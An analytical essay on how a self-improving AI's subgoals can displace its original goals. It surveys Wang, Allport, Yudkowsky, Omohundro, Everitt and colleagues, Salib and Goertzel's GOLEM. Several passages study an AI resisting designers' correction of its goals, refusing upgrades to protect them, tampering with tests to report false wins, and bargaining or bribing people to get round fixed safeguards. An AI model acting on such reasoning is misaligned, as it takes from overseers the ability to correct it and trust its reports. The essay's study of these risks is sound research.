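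An alienated goal still came from a parent goal and a belief, and the belief came from experience. Wang concludes that designers who want to influence an AI's goals have to shape its experience as well as choose its original goals, not that AI will escape control. Omohundro expects almost any AI to develop a drive to acquire resources. Wang agrees that such a goal is likely to form, and would try to stop it from becoming dominant.

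### Allport and the retired sailor

The psychology behind this view is older than AI. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued against theories that traced every adult motive to a few instincts. William McDougall, for instance, derived a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac from the parental instinct. Allport agreed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but he held that they become independent as a person matures, leaving only a historical connection. He compared this to a tree, which grows from a seed but is no longer fed by it.

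He gives everyday examples. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living becomes a wealthy banker and still craves the sea. A good workman can't bring himself to do careless work, even when doing the job well loses him money. A woman looks after an unwanted child for fear of what the neighbours will say, comes to love him, and stands by him when he becomes a criminal.

Such stories leave room for other explanations. Perhaps the banker always had a taste for adventure and the need for wages merely put him on a ship, in which case no means turned into an end. Allport therefore added evidence from experiments. Rats that had learned a task while hungry often went on performing it when they were full. Others kept to a long, difficult path for a time even after learning an easy short one. W. C. Olson put collodion, a solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears to make them scratch. A month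 after the experiment began, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still cleaning their ears a great deal. Industrial researchers found that workers who had sped up for special incentives kept the faster pace after the incentives ended.

These findings show behaviour outlasting its original cause, which is not enough to support Wang's claim. Allport himself noted that Olson's study left open whether the habit was permanent. Rats that keep taking the long path for a few more days may only be slow to update, and scratching an ear with nothing on it may not involve a goal.

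Allport expected behaviourists to say that conditioning explained everything. On their account, an angler stuck in the city wants to go fishing whenever the weather resembles that of earlier fishing trips. He answered that this makes people's interests depend on chance stimuli, whereas an established interest affects which stimuli people respond to. People with strong aesthetic interests, for example, notice and remember more of the items about art in a newspaper.

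McDougall had raised a harder problem. If exercise turns a means into a motive, our most practised skills should motivate us most, yet hardly anyone walks or gets dressed for the sake of it. Allport responded by narrowing his claim, deciding that only skills we are still learning motivate us. A learner is eager to drive, for example, while an experienced motorist drives to get somewhere. On his view, science, art and love continue to motivate people because nobody ever perfects them.

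If Allport's amendment applied to machines, Latin would become just a tool once the AI could read it fluently, but "learning languages" would not, because there is always another language to learn. Both the amendment and the Tileworld experiments suggest that the subgoals that need watching are those that can never be completed.

### Minds without a fixed top-level goal

People are also the main example in an argument by nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong. In *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, nostalgebraist asks why so many writers on AI risk picture an advanced AI with a single final goal that never changes and directs all its abilities. nostalgebraist calls such a mind a "wrapper-mind", as in the title of a later post, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022).

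As nostalgebraist points out, an AI that plays chess well does so because it has a routine for winning at chess. A final goal of making paperclips would not help it decide where to move its bishop. The same is true of much broader abilities, such as planning or proving theorems. If these routines fully explain an AI's competence, that competence is no evidence of a fixed goal directing them. Humans became far more capable than the other apes without acquiring such a goal. Their goals change over the years, and they often welcome the change.

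This helps Wang by undermining the assumption that every capable mind has a main goal that its subgoals must serve. But it shows only that a capable mind can do without a fixed goal, and Wang needs to show that a capable mind can't keep its subgoals tied to one. One answer to *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals* cites NARS as a design whose goals routinely compete and change. Another predicts that unstable goals will tend to become stable, because a mind with steadier goals has more influence over the future.

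In a later argument on the Alignment Forum, in the comments on *in defense of wrapper minds*, a defender of such minds imagines an environment so varied that no set of learned habits could cover it and still fit in the agent's memory. Training would then have to build a part that invents new habits, and that part would have to aim at whatever the training rewards and overrule any habit that stopped serving that aim. If so, an agent that became generally competent would also gain a safeguard against alienated subgoals.

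The critic replies that the agent could just as well use this part as a tool for whatever it already wants. People use their ability to plan this way, since evolution produced that ability without limiting it to spreading genes. Both sides are reasoning about hypothetical training runs, but the human case shows that selection can produce a general planner without controlling what it plans for.

### How much the case proves

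Wang is right that a permanent record of every derivation would take too many resources, but a system probably doesn't need one. Most subgoals, such as looking up a word or opening a file, last for seconds, and it hardly matters if the system forgets why it had them. The harm comes from forgetting the reasons for the few subgoals that consume resources for weeks.

Suppose the AI derives a million subgoals a day, and a thousand of them survive to the next day. If it deletes each derivation link along with its subgoal, it can delete 99.9% of the links within a day. A bag of fixed size also limits the number of subgoals that need links. Some links would need a short description of a parent goal that the system has since deleted, but these descriptions would take little storage compared with the dictionaries that language study accumulates.

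NARS already has part of what this requires. Hahm, Xu and Wang say in a note that it keeps a limited record of where a goal came from. OpenNARS 3.1.0 also keeps the separate pieces of evidence for a desire after merging them. A modified version could use this information to withdraw the archive's support for Latin once the AI had read the archive. The desirability of Latin would then fall from 0.77 back to 0.70, which is below the threshold.

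The effort of checking links supports Wang's view better than the memory needed to store them. A link records why the AI expected Latin to help, and finding out whether it still helps takes time and evidence. But the AI needs to check only its few large subgoals, and only occasionally. In the ten-week example, even a single review was well worth the effort.

His point about future usefulness proves less than it seems to. If there is a good chance that Latin will be needed for another archive, then Latin still has some value and the AI is right to give it some priority. That could justify keeping the dictionary and practising for an occasional hour, but not studying all day, and the point doesn't apply to subgoals that are unlikely to be useful again.

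*The self-organization of goals* also counts two different failures as goal alienation. In one, subgoal B displaces goal A. In the other, pursuing B unexpectedly makes A impossible, so the system has made a mistake. For example, an AI trying to become more intelligent might store its Latin vocabulary in a way that overwrites its mathematics. This sets back its intelligence growth, but if the AI stops as soon as it notices, learning Latin was still subordinate to the original goal. In the dialogue with Muehlhauser, Wang separates the two problems, saying that derived goals shift with experience and that even a system with perfectly fixed goals could do damage through ignorance.

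The claim about ignorance is hard to dispute, but it shows only that mistakes are inevitable. In his course notes, *Problem Solving and Decision Making*, Wang infers the inevitability of goal alienation directly from insufficient knowledge and resources. A lack of knowledge can explain why a system adopts a bad subgoal, but not why it keeps the subgoal after learning that it is bad. Wang has to rely on the shortage of resources, and therefore on the cost argument, to explain that.

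A system could also take a middle course between allowing only provably consistent subgoals and letting subgoals diverge freely. It could adopt a subgoal on weak evidence and drop it when the evidence changed. NARS already treats its beliefs in much this way.

A LessWrong reader responding to an announcement of Wang's 2012 paper couldn't tell whether Wang meant that practical methods of deriving goals must produce inconsistencies or that inconsistencies are desirable. Wang seems to believe something close to both, but his remarks on art and science support only the idea that alienation is desirable. Even that evidence is less neutral than it looks, because people who approve of music and mathematics are judging them by the motives they now have. An AI that had come to love dead languages might approve of the change just as much, but its designers, who wanted it to become more intelligent,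 would have no reason to agree.

Whether human evidence applies to machines depends on what causes functional autonomy in people. Wang would say the cause is a shortage of resources, which every real machine shares. That is plausible when a motive persists because the person has forgotten the reason for it. It is less plausible for phobias, which Allport also cites and which probably depend a good deal on how nervous systems learn fear. People also have no reliable record of how their motives arose, whereas a designer can decide what an AI records. The designers of NARS chose to have it process derived goals independently, so its behaviour shows that one can build a mind with functional autonomy but not whether one could build a mind without it.

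### Educating an AI

Wang told Muehlhauser that a friendly AI would come mainly from proper education rather than proper design. He thought nobody could design a safe AI in advance, just as nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. In his view, researchers would learn to bring up AIs by working with "baby AGIs", young versions of an artificial general intelligence (an AI that can handle problems of any kind).

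Muehlhauser agreed that an AI's instrumental goals would change with experience, but he expected an advanced AI to protect its final goals. He said that if a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to play through Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, we could be fairly confident it would succeed. Wang had already argued that initial goals don't always remain the dominant ones, and he closed the discussion without replying to Muehlhauser's point about final goals.

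The two men were partly arguing about different things. In NARS, an original goal can lose its influence without any change to its content, because other goals get more processing time. To prevent this, an AI would have to protect its final goal's share of processing time as well as the goal's wording. A designer could help by reserving a minimum share, an option neither man raised.

Education could do something similar from outside. In the running example, teachers could set the AI problems in mathematics and engineering so that other goals could gain priority. They could also stop praising its vocabulary and enter the main goal again every week. Wang conceded that full control over a system's experience is practically impossible and that education can't guarantee safety. Control is harder still with a self-improving AI, because it chooses much of its own experience. If it spends its time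 on Latin, most of what it learns will be about Latin, and so will many of the goals it derives next. Wang wanted teachers to take most care in an AI's early years, but in this example language study helps the AI early on and causes trouble only later.

One reader of the dialogue objected that humans are terrible at educating children, and that an AI would lack the predictable drives and physical limits that keep most adults in check. Another replied that children grow up, on average, to be average people, far from Bond villains. Someone else asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. The first reader also saw a problem with Wang's rejection of Muehlhauser's proposal to speed up safety research and slow down capabilities research. If nobody can make an AI safe by design, that is a reason not to spend money on trying, but not a reason to hurry to build one.

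## The view that a rational design prevents it

The designers of NARS let derived goals compete on equal terms with their parent goals. Yudkowsky made the opposite choice in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, where a subgoal's desirability comes entirely from its parent goal. The subgoal loses that desirability when the parent goal stops mattering or when the system no longer expects the subgoal to help achieve it.

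### Derived desirability

In Yudkowsky's numerical example, a system is deciding whether to bring about A. Bringing it about is worth 23.75 and not doing so is worth 8.94, so A has a net desirability of 14.81. An event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, so E inherits 83% of that, or 12.29. Then a goal that A serves loses some of its value. A's net desirability falls to 10.06 and E's falls to 8.35, although the system has learned nothing new about E. If A is reading the archive and E is learning Latin, learning Latin becomes less desirable when reading the archive does, because the system in effect applies something like the value formula to itself.

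Yudkowsky calls such a goal system "cleanly causal". In it, "desirable" means "leads to the main goal", which matters in long chains of subgoals. Suppose learning a new language usually gives the AI more to read, and reading more usually makes it more intelligent, but everything written in its fortieth language repeats what it already knows. A system that passed desirability down the chain automatically would study that language anyway. In Yudkowsky's design, the goal of becoming more intelligent gives the AI no reason to study it, because doing so wouldn't make the AI more intelligent.

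The design also offers a way around Wang's worry that a system limited to provably safe subgoals would never start learning. The AI can adopt a subgoal without proof if it believes the subgoal is useful, and it can form that belief from what people tell it. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that assigns a 10% probability to the claim that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects its programmers to make this claim nine times in ten if it is true, and once in 10,000 if it is false. When they make it, the AI's confidence rises to 99.9%. Teachers could start an AI on its first language in the same way. The AI would gain a belief that later evidence could overturn, not a second main goal.

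Yudkowsky accepts that a real system may store its subgoals and then form habits around them. In one of his examples, a programmer asks an AI for the time every evening for eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53, then one day asks at 7:13 and gets the answer "Six-thirteen". He proposes that the AI record where each habit came from, so that when a subgoal becomes invalid, the habits that served it do too. He expects the AI to cooperate, because a habit that ignores circumstances interferes with the AI's main goal.

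People often asked Yudkowsky whether an AI might come to find curiosity more interesting than the goal it was meant to serve. He thought they were imagining a human brain, where pulses of pleasure could strengthen a thought until it took over. In his design, a heuristic that succeeds can get more computing power, but its success can't change the main goal. Designers have to build in this restriction, and a system that learns from reward may lack it.

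### Why a rational system would guard its goals

A self-modifying AI could in principle rewrite its goal system, so Yudkowsky also has to explain why his design wouldn't. He argues that the AI would judge the rewrite by its existing goals and would nearly always expect bad results.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applies this reasoning to almost any capable AI, so he expects such systems to take great care when modifying themselves. If an agent that loves books somehow acquired the goal of burning them, it would stop collecting books and destroy the ones it had. The agent can foresee this before the change and refuse it. LessWrong's entry on subgoal stomps goes further and asserts that a sufficiently intelligent AI will not allow its goals to change.

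To explain why we should expect an AI to be rational in this way, Omohundro starts with someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could travel in circles forever, spending time and money without ending up anywhere better. Competitors exploit such flaws in people and animals, which creates pressure to correct them. A self-improving AI could search its own code for flaws that nobody has exploited yet. It would look for flaws like an alienated subgoal, which uses resources without serving the AI's own values. But Omohundro adds that the AI would remove its irrationalities only if doing so didn't take too many resources, and Wang's argument is largely about how many it would take.

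In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates the goal-preservation argument with a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it can judge "better" only by the number of paperclips that would result, so it will usually keep its goal.

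The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't recognise a worthier goal and switch. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had always been to make paperclips until something worthier came along. His answer is consistent, but it makes the claim hard to test. If every change of goal shows that the old goal was something else, no observation could show a rational agent abandoning its goal.

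Yudkowsky wants an AI to be able to change its goals. He lists preserving the current main goal among the subgoals that designers should avoid, because a benevolent AI should be able to discover that its programmers made a mistake. But he wants to prevent changes that the AI has no good reason to make, such as a subgoal taking over through habit.

### Which agents keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. In their model, the agent takes an action in the world at each step and also chooses what it will be like at the next step. It can replace its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, or its utility function, which scores how well things are going by its goal. Each step earns a score between 0 and 1, and later scores count for less. The agent values an action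 $a_t$ by

$$Q(a_t) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u + \gamma V^{\pi}\,\bigr]$$

Here $u$ is the score for the present step, $V^{\pi}$ is the total the agent expects from then on if policy $\pi$ makes its choices, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which differ in whose scores and whose choices they use in this calculation.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Predicts the choices of | What it does |
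|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present or its future policy | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | Has no preference, so may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

Suppose the AI in the running example considers replacing intelligence growth with the goal of knowing more words. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a steady score per step adds up to ten times that score. The AI now scores 0.6 a step on intelligence growth. After the change, it would score 1 a step by the new goal but only 0.1 by the old one. A hedonistic AI compares 6 with 10 and makes the change. A realistic AI compares 6 with 1 and refuses. An ignorant AI assumes it will go on acting as it does now, so it compares 6 with 6 and might do either.

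Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will keep acting optimally by its original goal, however it modifies itself. They prove this one step at a time. Suppose the agent is still choosing optimally and considers a new policy that would do worse after some possible observation. Every observation in the model has some chance of occurring, so adopting that policy would lower the agent's expected score. The agent therefore rejects it and is still choosing optimally at the next step.

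The theorem covers changes to policy as well as to goals, so it would also rule out the AI rewriting its timetable in favour of Latin. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent starts out optimal, and Everitt and colleagues themselves call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological". The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will change it, and how, that its goal neither rewards nor punishes self-modification as such, and that the world does not react to the modifications themselves.

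Even under these assumptions, a realistic agent might still cheat. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing AI that finds a bug in its text interface and can type a command to give itself the maximum score forever. A hedonistic agent would use the command, but a realistic one would not, because its future self would then have no reason to win at chess. However, the theorem doesn't rule out a realistic agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins. An AI that judged its intelligence by vocabulary tests could likewise corrupt the tests while keeping its goal intact.

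Protecting a goal also has drawbacks. A realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a goal they specified badly. If it is supposed to learn its goal gradually, it will want to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, because trying unpromising options lowers its expected score. Failing to explore could itself lead to subgoal alienation in an imperfect agent, since an AI that never tries a logic course can't find out that logic would do more for its intelligence than Finnish would.

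### Small mistakes that grow

No real system chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same kind of model but gives the agent one of four imperfections. The agent might choose actions that are slightly worse than the best available, have a goal slightly different from what people want, hold slightly inaccurate beliefs, or discount the future at the wrong rate. In each case a number, $\epsilon$, limits the size of the error.

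Only the first imperfection lets misalignment grow over time. In the worst case, up to a constant factor, the value that a self-modifying agent stands to lose from step $t$ onwards is

$$f^t = \min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the most that any agent could earn, so the possible loss grows exponentially until it reaches that maximum. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the maximum is 10. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, or 1% of the maximum, the possible loss reaches about 1 by step 23 and 10 by step 45.

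Discounting makes the loss grow. An agent with $\epsilon$ at 0.1 may accept any option that looks at most 0.1 worse than the best one. Suppose it can replace itself with a version that behaves perfectly for 22 steps and then starts to lose a full point of value. Discounted over 22 steps, that point counts for slightly less than 0.1, so the agent may accept the replacement. By step 23 the loss is no longer distant and counts in full. An agent that discounts the future less deteriorates more slowly. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and an error still at 1% of the maximum, the possible loss takes 460 steps to become total.

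The other three imperfections cause a loss that does not grow. An agent with mistaken beliefs still picks what is best according to those beliefs, so it never chooses a successor that it expects to do worse. But a loss that stays constant can still be large. Tětek and colleagues give a bound for inaccurate beliefs of

$$f_{\text{bel}} = \frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about 9.5 out of 10, and the agent could lose that much from the first step.

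This result favours Wang more than Yudkowsky, because we would expect imperfect choices from any system that lacks the time to find the best option. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it, and they do not claim that a typical agent would decay this fast. Their worst case is also an unusual successor that does well for a long time and then fails. But the running example is close to this case, because a version of the AI that values languages slightly too much would do well at first, when languages are useful, and do its damage later.

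### Changes that the system does not choose

Goals can also change without the AI deciding to change them. An AI might forget why it took up Latin, or find language study a little more rewarding after each successful lesson. Neither change involves a choice that the AI could reject based on its present goals.

Everitt and colleagues use a model in which ordinary learning does not count as self-modification. Their examples are SARSA and Q-learning, two standard methods by which an agent adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives. Such an agent acts differently after a thousand lessons than after one, but in the model it follows a single policy throughout, because a policy specifies what to do after every possible history. The theorem can rule out a policy that makes the AI fonder of languages every week only by assuming that the AI's policy was optimal to begin with.

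An AI might plausibly take the care Omohundro expects when it rewrites its planning module, but no system could deliberate at length every time it learns something. Yudkowsky's better answer is that the AI should predict its own habits and avoid forming one wherever it expects to need flexibility later. He also wants it to consciously check every decision that alters the goal system and consider the long-term consequences, because he thinks making those decisions out of habit could realistically lead to catastrophe.

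Both measures depend on foresight. In a 2002 exchange, *Re: supergoal stability*, Goertzel objected that predicting the stability of a complex system from first principles is very hard, and that people's intuitions about it are probably wrong. He compared such arguments to those made about the stability of weather systems before chaos theory became well known. Everitt and colleagues identify the same gap as the next problem to work on, because their agents already know what each modification will do, whereas a real agent would have to learn this.

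The safeguards need protection too. Yudkowsky points out that a feature will survive repeated self-modification only if the AI's self-model includes both the feature and a reason for it. Otherwise the AI may delete it as dead code. The records that tie Latin to the archive don't improve the AI's Latin, so a version that judged itself by language tests might consider them unnecessary. Goal preservation gives an AI a motive, absent for derived goals in NARS, to prevent subgoal alienation. That motive helps only while the AI can see the alienation happening.

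### Changing a goal on purpose

A rational agent sometimes has good reason to change its own goals. Omohundro mentions three exceptions to his argument, all arising because a system has to store its goals physically. A goal might refer to its own stored form. A goal might take up so much memory that the system deletes the parts it doesn't expect to need. Or the system might give itself a desire for revenge and let others see it, to deter attacks. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds two cases involving weak systems: a very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would give up some of its goals rather than lose everything.

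Häggström gives an example in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. The captor offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. Otherwise, it will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds. The maximiser works out that accepting leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that this depends on the agent's theory of rational choice. The two classical theories, causal and evidential decision theory, both recommend giving in. Functional decision theory, which is newer, more controversial and intended partly to make agents immune to such blackmail, apparently doesn't.

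*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions under which such changes make sense. The AI must expect that adopting the new goal will serve its old one better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its goal. For example, an AI might promise Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward, so she has no reason to believe the promise. If it visibly changes its goals so that it hates breaking its word, she can trust it, and both may benefit.

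Such a change amounts to deliberate subgoal alienation. The AI begins keeping promises as a means to its original goal, but this works only if it will go on keeping them when they no longer serve that goal. Suppose some linguists offer the AI in the running example a large computing cluster if it makes preserving dying languages one of its main goals. If the cluster adds more to its intelligence than the language work takes away, accepting serves its present goal. The AI will still be recording dialects years later, when the cluster is obsolete, because preserving languages will still be one of its main goals.

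A series of such bargains can take an AI far from its original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting a goal that gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a stronger AI whose goal is to maximise thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating outweigh the loss of every paperclip. After two rational choices, the original paperclip maximiser has the goal of ridding the universe of paperclips. It could have protected itself at the first step by resolving never to accept a later change that was worse by its original goal, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

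Competition can have the same effect. If many AIs compete for scarce resources, and others prefer to deal with those that care most about being good partners, each AI has a reason to care a little more about being a good partner and a little less about its original goals. Miller and colleagues argue that if competition is fierce enough and the AIs can't agree to limit it, the survivors will have given up almost all of their original goals. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change.

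An agent might also turn a means into an end because devotion works better than calculation. Yudkowsky considers a person who swears an oath and has a 1% chance of facing a situation where breaking it would be right. If knowing that the oath has exceptions halves the person's resolve, an unconditional oath may be better. For example, if full resolve normally achieves 100 units of good and half resolve achieves 50, the unconditional oath is better unless keeping it in the rare bad case would do more than about 5,000 units of harm.

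Yudkowsky doubts that this carries over fully to AI, since a machine need not lose resolve just because it knows when it would stop. Reconsidering does use resources, but the AI can avoid most of that use by committing temporarily, such as by studying Finnish for three weeks without reviewing the decision. Permanent devotion makes more sense when the AI has to convince someone else that it is committed, because a commitment it could cancel at the next review would not be very convincing.

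### Declining to improve

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib uses the same reasoning to argue that an AI would refuse an upgrade if it were unsure of keeping its goals.

He imagines an AI whose makers rewarded it for producing paperclips. During training, it came to value bending metal into shape rather than producing paperclips. It considers building a more capable successor and training it with the same reward. The successor might discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting. It would then serve the official goal better than the original AI, but it would also be a powerful rival for the metal the original AI wants to bend.

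Salib supports this with an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests with keys. Only opening chests earned a reward, but keys were scarce during training, so it learned to collect every key. When the experimenters put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

The AI could try to copy its goals directly, but in current systems, learned goals are spread across billions of parameters, and no one knows how to read them. Exact copies would have the same goals, but if the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy is a competitor. Faster hardware is safer, though Salib thinks even a large increase in speed could change what an AI cares about. These difficulties would be smaller for Yudkowsky's design because its main goal is explicit. Tětek and colleagues give Salib some support on different grounds. If small errors of choice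 do growing damage only in agents that modify themselves, an agent that knows it makes such errors has a reason not to modify itself.

Whether an AI refuses to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and making sure an improved version shares its goals. Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest, since most people can do it, and transferring goals is the hardest. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if they have any say in it. Progress has not levelled off so far, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. This is only weak evidence against him, because people still decide whether to build the next model.

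The AI in the running example has much less reason to refuse a risky upgrade than an AI that makes paperclips. Suppose a paperclip maker produces 100 units a year, and an upgrade would raise this to 105 but has a 10% chance of replacing its goal, after which it would produce none. Its expected output with the upgrade is 0.9 × 105 = 94.5 units a year, so it should decline. Now suppose the AI in the running example, whose main goal is intelligence growth, has an intelligence of 100 and faces the same odds. If it declines, its growth is zero, which is complete failure by its own standard. If it accepts, it has a 90% chance of gaining 5 units. It should accept unless losing its goal would be worse for it than losing 45 units of intelligence.

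Such a large loss is unlikely if, as Omohundro argues, intelligence is useful for almost any goal. A successor that switched to making paperclips would still pursue greater intelligence. So an AI whose goal is intelligence growth has less reason than most to protect that goal, and more reason to keep modifying itself. It could pause to look for safer methods if it valued the distant future enough, but it could not rule out self-modification permanently without giving up its main goal.

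Yudkowsky's advice would prevent this difficulty. He says that programmers who want an AI to concentrate on improving itself should never make self-improvement a main goal. They should ask why they want it and give the AI that reason as its goal. An AI that sought intelligence in order to help people could reject an upgrade that put helping people at risk. In the running example, the designers have already made the AI's main goal something they probably valued as a means.

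## The view that goals need continual repair

Even if its main goal is well chosen, a self-improving AI has to keep that goal through thousands of changes to itself, some of which it won't notice. Goertzel has worked on this problem since 2008. He first looked for goals that tend to survive self-modification, then tried to protect goals by holding part of the system fixed. By 2026 he wanted systems that continually repair their goals as they modify themselves.

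In a 2008 paper, Goertzel modelled self-modification as an operation that a system repeatedly applies to itself, with some randomness each time, and asked which goals would remain roughly intact. He thought it plausible that some goals people care about would. He said he had proved nothing and left open how serious goal drift is in practice.

One idea in the paper was to add a top-level goal that biases the AI towards keeping its existing objectives. A reader, Nick Tarleton, objected that defending a goal takes effort away from achieving it. He argued that if people can foresee situations where abandoning the goal will look deceptively good, the AI can too, and can be wary of them. Tarleton made an exception for an AI that is, and will remain, less intelligent than people or badly biased. A self-improving AI may not stay less intelligent than people for long, but it could stay biased, because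 an alienated subgoal is a bias and can last through many rounds of improvement.

Whether protection is worthwhile then depends on how likely the AI is to stay stuck on the subgoal without it. In the ten-week example, an AI that switches from languages at the right time gains 39 units and one that never switches gains 20. If protection always works and uses 5% of the AI's effort, or about 2 units, it is worthwhile when the AI would otherwise have more than about a one in ten chance of never switching.

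### Holding part of the system fixed

A friend told Goertzel that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent, who watches from outside and keeps nagging it about its original goals. Goertzel realised that he had already designed something similar, which he described in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010) and later named GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture). The Goal Evaluator, a program separate from the rest of the system, acts as the parent by scoring possible future worlds on how well they fulfil the goal.

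The AI acts according to its current operating program, and a Searcher looks for better ones. For each candidate, a Predictor estimates which future worlds it would probably lead to, and the Goal Evaluator scores those worlds. A Metaprogram then installs the candidate with the highest expected score. Suppose one candidate would spend all its time on dialects, with a 90% chance of a world that scores 0.2 and a 10% chance of one that scores 0.5. Its expected score is 0.23. Another candidate would study mathematics, with a 50% chance of a world that scores 0.8 and a 50% chance of one that scores 0.1, so its expected score is 0.45. The Metaprogram installs the mathematics program even if the current program spends all its time on dialects, because the current program plays no part in the choice.

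The AI can also replace its Predictor. A program called the Tester uses a database of the system's history to rate each candidate by how well it would have predicted the past. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel's overview of his work, distinguishes a "fixed GOLEM", which never changes its Metaprogram, Tester, Goal Evaluator or database structure, from an "adaptive GOLEM", which may change everything. Goertzel thinks the adaptive version would learn better but that safety would be easier to prove for the fixed one.

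Goertzel conjectured that such a system could be proved to keep its goals if those goals include preserving the architecture, the Goal Evaluator works correctly, and nobody interferes with the hardware. He began a proof but did not publish it. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) gives an informal argument instead.

Goertzel acknowledged that most of the difficulty lies in the Goal Evaluator. As the world changes, the evaluator has to update the details of the goal while keeping its spirit, and what counts as the spirit is very subjective. An evaluator built on the same design would need its own evaluator, a "Chinese grandparent", and the series would have to end somewhere, perhaps with a human.

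The running example shows another gap. The Tester never changes, but the records it relies on do, because a replaceable Memory Manager selects which ones to store or delete. If the Memory Manager keeps mostly records from the AI's early months, when languages were very useful, the Tester will favour Predictors that forecast that languages will stay useful.

By December 2024, Goertzel no longer thought fixed parts would work in AI at or above the human level, because he expected the adaptable parts to find ways around them. The AI could also ask, bribe or bargain with people to change whatever it couldn't change itself. A second AI guarding the first would help only if the guard had the right motives. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes the AI system he and his colleagues are building, similarly says that the core algorithms will stay fixed at first but that versions beyond the human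 level will redesign themselves.

### Remedies that make other problems worse

Herd and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that any fixed design will be enough. They divide goal changes into four kinds and find that the remedy for one tends to make another worse or to require a great deal from the designer.

| Kind of change | What happens | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | Things that predict reward become rewarding themselves | Hardwire the goals | Makes representation drift worse |
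| Representation drift | Learning changes what the concepts in a goal mean | Let many concepts carry value, as in people | Allows motivation drift and both kinds of hacking |
| Motivation hacking | The AI edits its motivations so that they are easier to satisfy | Judge actions by their predicted effect on present goals | Takes far more computation |
| Representation hacking | The AI alters its picture of the world so that its goals seem fulfilled | The same, with goals that no simulation can fulfil | Makes goals harder to define |

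Hardwiring "become more intelligent" as the only goal would stop language study from becoming rewarding by association, but it would leave the AI open to representation drift. Herd and colleagues borrow the example of an AI built to maximise diamonds. A diamond is a fairly simple arrangement of carbon atoms and much easier to define than intelligence, yet the AI might misapply even that definition once it had learned about quarks.

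Richard Loosemore proposes giving value to a very large number of concepts, so that a shift in any one makes little difference. But if value spreads from one concept to another by association, it can also spread from real things to imitations. An AI that values rabbits might simulate them instead of looking after a habitat for real ones. Asking the AI to check with people before it does anything they might dislike is sensible but incomplete, because the AI has to interpret that instruction too.

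Herd and colleagues leave this as a dilemma between motivation systems modelled on the brain and hardwired goals. Their analysis is a good argument for continual repair, though they don't propose it. If every design allows some kind of goal change, the system needs a way to notice such changes and reverse them.

### Making each change smaller than the last

One of an AI's goals might also be to improve its goals. In a 2020 blog post, Goertzel considered an AI that pursues some aim, rewrites its goal in the spirit of the original, and then pursues the rewritten version, which includes the same instruction to rewrite. Small errors could build up over the resulting series of goals. He sketched a reason to think the series converges, so that far enough along, each goal is almost the same as the next.

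That would reassure an AI late in the series, but not the people who started it, because Goertzel found no reason to think that the early, human-like goals would survive. He compared the series to the Koch snowflake, a shape drawn by adding ever smaller triangles to the sides of a triangle. The first few rounds change the shape so much that it no longer looks like the original triangle, and later rounds hardly change it.

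The 2024 metagoals are meant to bring about this kind of convergence deliberately. The simplest one tells the AI to choose its self-modifications so that

$$d\bigl(G(t+N),\,G(t)\bigr) < c \cdot d\bigl(G(t),\,G(t-N)\bigr)$$

Here $G(t)$ is the AI's set of goals at time $t$, $d$ measures how different two sets of goals are, $N$ is a length of time, and $c$ is a number below 1. Each change in the goals must be smaller than the one before it by at least a fixed factor.

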